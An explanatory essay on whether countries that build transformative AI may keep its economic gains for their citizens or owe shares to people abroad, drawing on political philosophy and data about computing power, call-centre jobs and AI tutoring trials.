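# National partiality and global justice in sharing the gains from transformative AI

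## What is the dispute about national loyalty and AI gains?

National partiality means giving the interests of one's compatriots more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. Governments practise it whenever they pay for hospitals at home before equally needy hospitals abroad, and philosophers have argued for about fifty years over how much of this partiality is justified. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question in a new form because a few countries host the companies that build it. If those companies become very rich, the governments of those countries will have to decide whether the wealth is for their own citizens or they owe some of it to everyone.

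Suppose a company in a rich country builds AI systems that do most office work, and earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year from them. The government taxes the profits and proposes to pay every citizen an equal yearly dividend. A farmer in a poor country reads about the plan and asks why only the rich country's citizens will get the money. She did not build the AI, but neither did most of the people who will get it. Because the dividend depends on citizenship rather than contribution, a citizen who retired before the company existed will receive the full amount, while a foreign engineer who wrote part of the software on a temporary visa will receive nothing.

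Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, noticed the same mismatch between contribution and benefit in states generally. Foreign workers often put more into a society than they get out of it, and citizens with severe disabilities from birth keep their benefits whatever they put in, which most people think is right. So the government needs some other reason for not sharing the gains beyond its border. Its citizens might say that they share a history and institutions, or that looking after them is their state's job and everyone would be looked after if every state did its job. These are different kinds of reason, and much of the dispute is about telling them apart.

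### The terms

A general duty is a duty that a person has toward everyone, such as the duty not to run over a pedestrian. An associative duty is a special duty toward particular people because of a relationship with them, such as family or shared citizenship. Parents, for example, must feed their own children but do not have the same duty to the children next door. People ordinarily take associative duties to be strong, according to *The ethics of partiality* (Lange 2022), a survey of the field. A father might have to risk his life to pull his own child out of a river, but not to save a stranger's child. A woman who can help only one person might have to help her sister, even if a stranger's need is more urgent.

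Lange also distinguishes the partiality that morality permits from the partiality that it requires. If the government is merely permitted to prefer its citizens, it does not wrong them by sending some of the dividend abroad, but it might wrong them if it has an associative duty to them.

Lange lists compatriots among the people who may hold such claims, along with children, spouses and colleagues. Compatriots may not belong on this list. Nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of their compatriots. The usual defence of partiality appeals to the personal attachments that shape a person's life, and Goodin thinks this defence applies weakly, if at all, to nationality.

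The farmer's complaint is an instance of what Lange calls the distributive objection. Imagine three people, A, B and C, who all owe each other the same general duties. A and B become friends. The friendship is already good for them, and it now gives each of them extra claims on the other, so C, who may be the neediest of the three, loses out whenever A or B has to choose whom to help. People who were already fortunate in their relationships get a further advantage. A common reply is that A and B owe C no less than before and only owe each other more. That is a fair point, but C benefits from those duties only if enough is left after A and B have helped each other.

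Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person matters equally and in their own right, whatever their country. An emergency doctor who treats the worst injured first, without asking for passports, acts on this view. It does not call for a world government. Martha Nussbaum (1994), in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, points out that the Stoics, the ancient philosophers who developed the idea of a "world citizen", were not proposing a world state.

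Cosmopolitanism alone also doesn't determine how money should be divided. *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (2005) describes one common interpretation of it, which demands that principles of distribution apply equally to everyone in the world. A strong form of this is global egalitarianism, the view that inequalities between people in different countries are unjust unless they can be justified to everyone, as with inequalities within a country. If two nurses do the same work on either side of a border and one earns five times as much as the other, a global egalitarian wants a justification that the worse-paid nurse could accept, just as she could ask for one if they worked in the same city.

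Someone who believes only in a global minimum asks whether the worse-paid nurse has enough. A global minimum is a level of rights and living standards that the world owes to everyone, above which inequality between countries is not unjust. School meals work this way, since they make sure that no child goes hungry but don't even out what children eat at home. In *Critical Notice*, a review of a book by the American philosopher John Rawls, Tan (2001) explains that a duty to assist poor societies ends once they can sustain decent institutions, whereas a distributive principle applies for as long as there is inequality. For the farmer, a global minimum might mean a clinic, a school and a secure income, with no further claim on the dividend.

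Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy, labour and national security at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. It would change whether offices in most trades need staff, all at once, and it would change armies too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) set a similar bar in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, counting a technology as transformational if it profoundly affects many aspects of life. They accept that their argument may not apply to AI if it falls short of that. The whole dispute depends on the same condition. If AI were just one more profitable industry, the dividend would be small, and the farmer's question would be the old one about the profits from oil or cars. Her question matters more the wider the gap that AI opens between countries.

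### Three questions

For decades philosophers treated this as a dispute between statists, who held that states may, or even must, put their own people first, and cosmopolitans, who held that the scope of justice is global. Beitz, who took part from the beginning, recalls in *Fifty Years of Global Justice* (2018) that by the early 2000s many philosophers found the contrast too crude to be of much use. The dividend case shows why. Asking people whether they side with the citizens or the farmer combines at least three questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on another.

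On the instrumental account, national ties are only a means to global justice, and national partiality is justified only by how it serves everyone's interests or general duties. Goodin compares states to lifeguards. If hundreds of people on a beach all dive in to save a struggling swimmer, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown, so the beach appoints a lifeguard. Her special duty to the swimmer gets its whole force from everyone's general duty to save the drowning. In the same way, he argues, citizenship gives each state responsibility for its own people. Nussbaum applies the same reasoning to the family. She argues that parents do not really believe their own children matter more than other people's, and that their extra care is good because children on the whole do better that way.

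National ties have independent moral weight if they give reasons for action that don't derive from benefits to everyone. Someone who sits with a sick friend does it for the friend, and would find it odd to hear that the visit is good only because such visits make the world run more smoothly. People disagree about whether sharing a nationality is anything like friendship.

If national ties do have this weight, does global justice still come first? The priority of global justice is the claim that national partiality is permissible only within limits that global justice sets. A teacher may help her own daughter revise every evening, but she may not raise her daughter's mark when she grades the class. Her love gives her real reasons to favour her daughter, but those reasons don't apply to grading.

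Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A friendship can be good for a whole office and still matter for its own sake, so a proof that national preference serves everyone would not show that national ties have no weight of their own. Nor would the failure of this instrumental defence show that they do. Miklós (2009), in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice*, rejects both defences. In his view, the instrumental one needs implausible assumptions about the facts. The other holds that national ties matter in themselves, but its defenders have not found a way, acceptable to liberals, for the goods of a political community to override the claims of outsiders.

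Giving national ties independent weight also doesn't settle whether they take priority over global justice. Tan argues in *Justice without Borders* (2004) that cosmopolitans had tried to reconcile their view with patriotism in two unsatisfactory ways. Some valued national commitments only as means to cosmopolitan goals, which misses what patriots value in them. Others made room for those commitments by giving up the demand for equal concern across the world, which fails people drawn to cosmopolitanism by global inequality. Tan wants to keep both the moral worth of national ties and the egalitarian limits on them. On a view like his, the citizens may want a dividend for their own sake, as members of one country, and may pay for it from whatever share global justice assigns them.

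The instrumental account, by contrast, settles the priority question in principle, because it holds that national duties are only general duties that the state system has divided among states. It can still support strongly national policies. Hospital patients do better with a doctor of their own than with a little of every doctor's time, and Goodin grants that if the world had assigned its responsibilities well, putting compatriots first would be the best way to serve everyone. Someone who believes that it has could defend a citizens-only dividend as firmly as any patriot. Goodin judged priority for compatriots to be often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong in the world as it stood, and one reason he gives for reassigning resources is that some states may have many people to look after and too little to do it with. The two disagree about facts, which AI could change in either direction. Profits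 concentrated in a few states would make the assignment worse, while cheap AI services might help poor states look after their people.

People who agree that global justice comes first can still be far apart on how to share an AI dividend, because they disagree about what global justice demands. Suppose a government has $100 billion to hand out, and its fair share of the cost of a global minimum is $10 billion. Someone who thinks justice requires only that minimum would send $10 billion abroad and let citizens divide the rest. A global egalitarian would ask how keeping the other $90 billion could be justified to people abroad. Although both put global justice first, the person who favors the minimum may end up closer to a generous patriot than to the egalitarian.

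### Gains and control

The farmer's question was about AI gains, meaning the income, wealth and useful services that AI produces. Control is the power to decide how advanced AI is built, who may use it and for what. Gains and control are often separate in ordinary life. For example, an investor with non-voting shares receives profits but has no say in how the company is run, and a town councillor votes on the budget of a swimming pool she never uses.

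Suppose the government relents and sends the farmer a yearly payment. She still has no say in whether the same AI systems go into weapons that threaten her country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a claim to benefit materially from the technology. They distinguish this from a right to a say in how it is governed, though they think such a right probably exists too.

The reasons for sharing wealth also differ from the reasons for sharing control. Poverty, or bad luck in one's place of birth, is a reason to give someone a share of the wealth, but not obviously a reason to give her a vote on how engineers train the next system. Exposure to a technology's dangers is a reason to give her a voice, even if she is rich. Similarly, a government may have good security reasons to keep a dangerous technology under its own control, but those reasons do not justify keeping the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh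 make a related point that when it would be dangerous to spread knowledge of a technology with both harmful and helpful uses, its benefits can still be shared as tools or services.

In practice, control over AI affects who receives its gains. A state that alone decides who may use an AI system can stop the service, and a legislature that approves a payment to foreigners can cancel it the next year. Sharing money while keeping control therefore leaves the recipients dependent on continued goodwill. Philosophy offers less help with control than with distribution. Beitz lists global political justice, meaning the principles for the structure and rules of global political institutions, among the neglected parts of the subject.

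### How the debate reached AI

The modern debate grew out of a gap in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which held that inequalities within a society are just only if they leave its worst-off members better off, but set no such test for inequalities between countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the debate to Rawls because his readers used his ideas to argue against international inequality, though he had not done so himself.

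Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979, revised 1999), argued that a principle of distributive justice should apply internationally because the world economy, like a national economy, is a system of cooperation. In 1988, Goodin argued that duties to compatriots are general duties that states carry out on everyone's behalf. Nussbaum, in a 1994 essay replying to calls for a renewed American patriotism, asked readers to give their first allegiance to humanity. Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), accepted a duty to help struggling societies until they can run decent institutions, but rejected any principle of distribution beyond that. Tan responded in 2004 by defending global equality in a way that left room for national loyalty.

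AI has since entered the debate, most directly in the 2026 paper by Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh. They argue that everyone, including farmers, has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They reject only claims to exclusive benefit, and allow that some people may have a claim to a larger share on grounds of cost, effort, skill and contribution. On those grounds, the visiting engineer would have a better case for the dividend than the retired citizen.

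## How unevenly would AI gains fall across countries?

Researchers can measure fairly well where AI companies build and earn, but they know much less about who benefits from using AI. Those benefits can reach countries that earn none of the profits. A trader in Nairobi can get a lot out of a system whose profits all go to California, just as people everywhere use mobile phones that only a few countries make.

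### Where the computing power and the money are

AI runs on specialised chips, so their location is a good guide to where the industry is. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks them through customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which faces American limits on buying advanced chips. All other countries share less than a fifth. The American share is growing. It was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter.

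Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%. An American company's data centre in Ireland counts as Irish by location and American by ownership. Ownership better indicates who gets the profits, while location matters more for construction work and local taxes.

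The United States also leads on other measures, but its margin varies. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which draws on the same report, lists Germany next with 529, then Britain with 523 and China with 449. The number of data centres is a poor measure of AI capacity, since China has fewer than Germany but far more AI computing power. The American lead is much smaller in notable AI models released in 2025, with 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

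AI revenue and investment are less evenly spread across countries than AI models. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds make the comparison uncertain.

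Some of the spending does reach other countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* describes a study in which AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% two years earlier, with Mexico and Taiwan each supplying about a quarter of them. So the building boom pays factory workers and shareholders well beyond California, though neither Taiwan nor Mexico is a poor country by the farmer's standards.

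### How the gap could widen

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could reverse the gains developing countries had made by joining the world economy, because it saves labour and tends to reward a few winners, mostly in rich countries.

Suppose an American phone company pays a firm in Manila $10 million a year to answer customers' calls, and then an AI system does the same work for $3 million. The phone company saves $7 million, which goes to its shareholders or customers. The AI company receives the $3 million and pays some of it to the data centre's owner. The world is richer overall because the same work takes fewer people, but Manila loses the whole contract, including $7 million in wages. The damage is temporary if the call-centre workers soon find other jobs that pay as well. Otherwise, the Philippines bears a lasting loss while the gains go to other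 countries.

Countries such as India and the Philippines won this business because their workers cost less, and that advantage shrinks when AI can do the work. ETV Bharat's *AI May Shrink Traditional IT Maintenance, Call Centre Markets, Impact Hiring* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, believes AI is already narrowing India's labour-cost advantage and prompting some clients to take work back in-house. Nasscom has good reason to reassure clients, so the admission carries some weight. It also expects cheaper software to bring in smaller customers who could not afford custom work before.

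Taxes are the last step. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, point out that governments raise more from taxes on labour than from any other source. They borrow a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is, for illustration, 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, the ceiling drops from about 46% of national income to about 18%. The American government could make up the difference by taxing AI companies, but the Philippine government would find that much harder because the companies are abroad. Irwin and colleagues add that multinationals often move the legal ownership of software to affiliates in low-tax countries, so the countries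 where their customers live do not collect much tax either.

The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Epoch's figures strongly support the claim that the profits will go to a few owners. The tax problem is still mostly a forecast, which Irwin and colleagues base on how earlier digital companies avoided tax. The evidence for the effect on wages is weaker than the evidence on profits but stronger than the evidence on tax, and call centres are the best place to look for it.

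### Call centres as a test

For years, call centres gave people in poorer countries a way into office jobs, but the work is mostly routine conversation, which chatbots can increasingly handle. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

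The timing alone would not prove much, but Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two moved together until ChatGPT came out. Since then, call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. AI is the most likely cause, although companies may also have hired too many agents during the pandemic. Only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

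The Philippines looks like a counterexample. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports that the industry association counted 1.68 million contact-centre employees in 2025, up from 1.62 million the year before. Revenue grew by 6.9%.

Both figures can be right. If translation software lets an agent in Cebu do the work of two agents in Ohio, worldwide employment falls while Philippine employment rises. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI lowers the language barrier. The same article cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Easier trade in labour helps poorer countries as long as an agent using AI is better value than AI alone.

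The Philippine industry has become less confident that this will last. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July its main association, IBPAP, cut the targets it had set in 2022. The table covers the whole outsourcing industry, about nine-tenths of which is contact centres, and adds revenue scenarios from *IBPAP unveils 2028 strategy for AI, jobs and higher-value services* (Daily Tribune, 2026).

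| | Revenue | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, reported | about $40 billion | 1.89 million |
| 2028, target set in 2022 | $59 billion | 2.5 million |
| 2028, high scenario | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million |
| 2028, low scenario | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million |

In the low scenario, revenue grows by about 7% while jobs fall by about 2%. That is much milder than the Manila example, where revenue fell along with jobs. The 2025 figure may make employment look slightly better than it was. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", without work or pay, for up to six months while still formally employing them, and unions say this hides job losses. Ammachchi cites an allegation that the American company TTEC has put at least 1,500 people on this status.

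### The case that markets will spread the gains

People who expect markets to spread the gains can accept all of the figures on computing power, because their argument depends on price. If several companies sell similar AI services, they expect competition to push prices down and users to keep most of the benefit.

American AI companies already face some competition. Heffernan describes Chinese models as cheaper than American ones and often at the top of the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. He cites an estimate that the American lead is about six and a half months. A company with that short a lead can charge a lot for its newest model, but probably not for last year's. Many Chinese models also have downloadable weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the maker for each use, and the maker can't switch them off.

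Poor countries may gain more from using AI than from trying to build it. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that most of their governments are too indebted to fund expensive AI industries but can still make it easier for businesses to adopt AI.

The strongest evidence that using AI can pay off in a poor country comes from a school trial in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the trial, which Google ran with Fab AI, an organisation that works on AI in education for poorer countries. The researchers registered the trial in advance and randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms to two groups of 24. For eight weeks, teachers in one group used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which works through problems by asking students questions, in half of their weekly lessons. The other group carried on as usual.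 Students then took a maths test without AI.

The classes assigned to Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The estimate counts every student in those classes, however much they used the tool, and its standard error is 0.029, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Black Engineer's *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI’s Impact on Math Education* reports that Google equates this gain, from about 12 hours of lessons, with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that a typical year of school there adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so it reflects slow progress in ordinary lessons as well as good tutoring.

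The result calls for some caution because Google makes the product and helped run the trial, and because the main analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 students who enrolled. However, the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their trials, lists the dropout as unrelated to which group students were in. According to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), the students who were already strongest gained most.

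The teachers may also have mattered as much as the software. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students studied Esperanto. Compared with students who could only browse the web, those who had ChatGPT and a short written guide to learning with it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher, while those who had ChatGPT without the guide scored only 0.09 higher. This was a single lab session in a rich country, but it suggests that a free chatbot on a phone helps students much less than a chatbot with a trained teacher.

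Cost is another obstacle. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, sets a target of about $0.34 per student per year for mass schooling. At the prices it gives for Gemini 3 Pro, then one of Google's best models, $0.34 would not pay for a single half-hour chat. Small open models cost less than a hundredth as much, but researchers still have to train them to teach just as well.

Kinoti (2026) announced in *Empowering Educators and Learners in Sub-Saharan Africa* that Google is giving teachers in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa its downloadable Gemma models, with help from Fab AI and the Gates Foundation. This is a good sign for access but weak evidence for the market argument, because a company and a charity are choosing to share.

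### What would make deliberate sharing unnecessary

The size of the gap is still uncertain. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world output range from 1% to 45%. At the low end, there might be little gain for markets to spread.

Someone who thinks justice requires only a global minimum could be satisfied with markets under three conditions. Schools like those in Sierra Leone would have to get similar results while paying for the software and training themselves. People who lose call centre jobs would have to find others that pay as well, though judging by Revelio's figures, most currently don't. And governments in countries that only use AI would have to keep enough tax revenue to run clinics and schools.

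A global egalitarian would want more than absolute gains for people in poor countries. Cheap AI tutoring could help the children of a farmer in a poor country pass their exams, but if AI also raised incomes in California several times as fast as the farmer's, the farmer would be further behind Californians despite being better off than before.

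## Does everyone have a claim to the wealth that AI creates?

Whether the farmer can complain about falling behind Californians depends on whether she had a claim to any of the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that everyone has some claim, and they begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Forceps became standard only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated a similar device in public in 1723. By contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design for free in 1959.

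Most people would say the Chamberlens did something wrong. It is harder to say exactly what, and whether a company or a rich country would do the same wrong by keeping its AI gains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, based on human rights, the duty to do good, the accident of birth, shared knowledge and the rules of the world economy. They don't think any one of them is decisive. Only some of the arguments would leave the farmer with no further claim once she had a clinic, a school and a secure income.

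### Need and the duty to do good

The human rights argument starts from the idea that everyone has a right to basic goods such as food, healthcare and schooling. When a technology is the only way to provide them, as a drug can be in an epidemic, the people who need it have a claim that outweighs the owner's wish to keep it exclusive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the same holds when a technology is merely the best feasible way. On their view, if AI becomes the best feasible way to diagnose patients in a village without a doctor, the villagers have a claim to it.

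They concede that AI may not yet be necessary for most such purposes. Another difficulty is that human rights bind governments first, so the villagers' claim is against their own state before it is against a company in California. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state can't or won't do its duty, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. The claim also ends once people's basic rights are met, though what those rights require can grow. Nobody had a right to antibiotics in 1900, before they existed, and a decent minimum may one day include services that only AI makes affordable.

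The duty to do good has no such limit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid relying on act consequentialism, the theory that people must always do whatever has the best results overall, because many people find it too demanding. They use a weaker principle: someone who can do an enormous amount of good with little sacrifice ought to do it. The principle is easy to apply to Volvo's seat belt, since a design costs nothing to copy. It is harder to apply to AI because companies spend huge sums to build the systems, and every answer uses chips and electricity.

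Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gains. This makes the mild principle much more demanding. If a cost counts as small whenever other people gain far more, a company might have to give away most of what it earns, a kind of demand that puts people off consequentialism. They acknowledge that some philosophers count the absolute cost, and on that view the argument supports much less sharing.

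A duty to do good may not give anyone a claim, either. Someone who walks past a charity collector may be acting badly, but the collector can't accuse him of keeping her money. If the duty to do good were the only reason to share AI gains, the farmer would have no more claim to them than the collector has to the passerby's money.

### The accident of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is about fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country. No child chooses where to be born. Many people think it is unfair for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, a view philosophers call luck egalitarianism. Access to earlier technologies such as steam power and electricity strongly influenced which countries became rich. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that people who control advanced technology should use it to make life chances fairer.

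This claim extends beyond basic needs. Even if the farmer had everything in the global minimum, her children would have a claim as long as their prospects were worse only because of their birthplace. But not everyone has this claim. A Swiss pensioner, who was lucky in her birthplace, could not use it to ask for a share of American profits.

The argument's main weakness is its step from unfairness to duty. If rain falls on one village and misses the next, most people would want the lucky village to help, but fewer would say that it owes half its harvest. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick and others have held that such duties arise only when someone has wronged someone else, or within certain shared institutions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that ordinary morality takes fairness seriously. It does, but this shows only that fairness is one reason to share, not how much a country must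 give up for it.

One reason to give the unlucky technology rather than money is practical. Rich countries could even out life chances by sending cash, but they aren't doing so, and AI may get around some of the obstacles that hold up aid.

### Who made AI possible

The knowledge argument is based on the shared work behind AI rather than on anyone's need or bad luck. Modern computers run on logic that mathematicians such as Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, and AI companies rely on public universities, power grids and text that other people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that science is a long-running joint project, that people who take from its shared stock of knowledge should add to it, and that people who contribute to the project today should get something back.

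Many of the people who contribute to AI live in poorer countries. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, describe how the industry draws minerals, data and labour from low- and middle-income countries, where some workers earn low wages and suffer trauma from the work. They warn that these countries may bear much of the burden and miss out on the benefits.

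The best-known objection comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues that receiving a public good, meaning one that people can't easily be kept from enjoying, does not by itself create a debt. Neighbours may enjoy hearing a pianist practise beside an open window, but she can't bill them for it. By the same reasoning, a company does not owe the world money merely because it relies on mathematics that already existed.

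Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the neighbours, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into a product, which is closer to recording the pianist and selling the recording. This is a good answer for training data. It is less convincing for older knowledge, because calculator makers also actively use Boole's logic, and hardly anyone thinks they owe the world a share of their profits. Everyone else can also still use Boole's logic.

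Even the recording creates a debt only to the pianist, not to the whole street. A farmer who has never written anything online, and whose country supplies no minerals, seems to have contributed nothing that a company could repay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see this problem, and mention fishers, young children and people on remote islands. They reply that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical course is to spread the benefits to all. That would be a sensible rule for paying royalties, but it doesn't show that each person has earned one.

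The knowledge argument does not cap people's claims at basic needs, but it ties payment to the size of each person's contribution, so a poor person who contributed little would get little.

Nozick was writing about debts that others may collect by force. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that a company could still have a duty of fairness to give something back, even if nobody may force it to. Nozick's argument applies to taxes because governments collect them by force. But the argument does not help citizens who want the dividend for themselves. If a government may not tax an AI company to pay the farmer, it is hard to see why, on Nozick's reasoning, it may tax the company to pay a retired citizen who also did nothing to build the system.

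### The goods of the earth

One way to include the islander is to base the claim on natural resources, which nobody made. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth was the common property of all, and modern philosophers such as Hillel Steiner have defended a global trust for them. AI uses land, minerals and energy, so on this view its makers would owe everyone something for using them, regardless of need. But this claim may not be worth much, because raw materials make up a tiny part of an AI chip's price.

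The Catholic Church teaches a broader version, which it calls the universal destination of goods. It holds that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone, so people may own private property but must use it with others in mind. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a formal papal letter on protecting the human person in the time of AI, includes this among the principles of Catholic social teaching, along with solidarity and the common good. If the principle covers what people make from the earth's goods as well as the raw materials, no company or country can treat AI as entirely its own.

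Leo also warns, in a passage quoted in Interaksyon's *Magnifica Humanitas*, that AI tends to "amplify the power of those who already possess economic resources", expertise and data. He adds that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. His criticism therefore applies even to a country that shares its AI gains generously but keeps all the control. The principle does not settle how large anyone's share should be, and people who don't believe that God gave the earth to humanity would need another reason to accept it, such as Paine's.

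### The rules of the world economy

The last of the five arguments concerns institutions. Trade rules, financial markets and sanctions affect nearly everyone, and people can't opt out of them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that a system with this much power over people must be fair to them, and that the present one isn't. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poor countries to foreign competition. Governments and companies also treat whoever holds power in a country as entitled to sell its oil or minerals, even if that person is a dictator. Companies that benefit from unfair rules should help to remedy the unfairness, and AI gives them an unusually powerful way to do it.

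Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate that unequal exchange drained $242 trillion from low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2015, about thirty times what they received in aid. The estimate depends on valuing poor countries' labour and resources at rich-country prices, so an economist who thinks wages differ mainly because productivity does would not accept the whole sum as a measure of injustice. The examples of specific unfair rules are better evidence.

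This argument's weak point is its link to AI. If trade rules are unfair, the obvious remedy is to change them, and free access to a chatbot doesn't compensate a country for being shut out of a market. Whether the claim has a limit depends on what fairness between countries requires. Some philosophers, including Beitz, would apply the same egalitarian principles to the world as to a single country. Others accept weaker principles, and some deny that full duties of economic justice exist without a shared state.

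### What a claim to benefit leaves open

Even if all five arguments succeed, the government with $100 billion to hand out could still pay most or all of it to its own citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh require only that the farmer get a significant benefit she can actually use, and it need not be cash. Free medical advice and crop forecasts from AI might satisfy her claim if they really improve her life, even though she receives no part of the dividend.

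They don't argue for equal shares or give a formula for how much is enough. In their view, the amount depends on factors such as how badly off people are, how large the gains are, who contributed and whether others are doing their share. Their conclusion leaves companies in control and counts ordinary sales as one way of sharing, so their employer, Google DeepMind, could easily accept it. But they doubt that markets alone would be enough for a technology as important as advanced AI, and they discuss new public institutions and ways to redistribute the profits.

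### The case for the country that builds it

Rawls offered the classic defence of letting a country keep what it produces. In *The Law of Peoples*, he imagines two countries that start with about the same wealth. One invests in industry, and the other prefers what he calls "a more pastoral and leisurely society". Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Because both countries chose freely, Rawls sees no reason to tax the industrial one to benefit the other. He gives a similar example about population growth. In both cases, a permanent principle of global equality would make people who planned ahead pay for those who didn't.

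Rawls's duty of assistance covers only "burdened" societies, which lack the resources, skills or political traditions that decent institutions need. It ends once they have such institutions, even if they are still fairly poor. He thought this was enough because he believed a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and the character of its people, rather than on its natural resources.

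Rawls's view and the human rights argument may have similar results for a farmer without a clinic. They differ once her country has working institutions and she is still poor. In *Global Justice without an end?* (2005), Tasioulas agrees with Rawls that the duty should have a cut-off point, but thinks Rawls set it too low and that it should secure everyone's right to an adequate standard of living. Applied to AI, this would give the farmer a higher minimum but no share of any further wealth the rich country gains.

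The British philosopher David Miller defends the idea of national choice more fully. *National Responsibility and Global Justice by David Miller* (2009), a review of his 2007 book, describes his starting point: people who see a picture of a starving person may see a victim, but they may also wonder what that person could have done to avoid the situation. Miller wants to keep both thoughts. He thinks self-governing nations should generally enjoy the benefits and bear the burdens of their own decisions. In *National responsibility and global justice* (2008), he still holds that the world must protect people's basic needs and treat them fairly, and he sees these protections as conditions for self-government. He doesn't think they amount to global equality.

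It matters whether a payment to the farmer is help or something that already belongs to her. Tan takes up the British philosopher Brian Barry's point that nobody can say what it would be generous to give away until they know what is theirs. If the AI gains belong entirely to the producing country, its payments are gifts, and it can attach conditions. If part of the gains belonged to others all along, paying them is more like returning a lost wallet. Barry thought a rich country could still withhold money from a government that abuses human rights or spends vast sums on weapons, just as someone may refuse to repay a debt if the money would be used to do harm. But the country would have to justify the refusal.

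### Does AI fit the story of two countries?

Rawls's example depends on the two countries starting out equal and having the same options. That is roughly true of the United States and France. France had universities, engineers and money, and it could have invested more in AI. If it ends up poorer for that reason, it has a weak case for a share of American profits. Sierra Leone can't afford enough teachers, let alone data centres, so its lack of AI investment doesn't reflect a preference for a quieter life.

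Rawls also assumes that the richer country became richer through its own efforts. American AI depends heavily on the rest of the world, but some kinds of dependence create stronger claims than others.

Supplying chips is the weakest basis for a foreign claim to AI wealth, because customers already pay Taiwan's TSMC very well. A restaurant that pays its fishermen a fair price does not also owe them a share of its profits.

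Most of the eight Google researchers who published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 were born outside the United States. Immigrant engineers are paid for their work, and a defender of national responsibility could say that a country should profit from good policies such as welcoming talented foreigners. The countries that paid for the engineers' schooling have a stronger complaint, since they may get little back. Yet those countries chose to let people leave, and most of us would not want them to do otherwise.

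Data creates a stronger claim. Companies trained their models on text and pictures from all over the world, mostly without paying the people who made them. American decisions about saving and hard work did not produce those books and websites. But the people who made them are spread unevenly around the world. Someone whose language barely appears online contributed little to the models, which may also work badly in that language.

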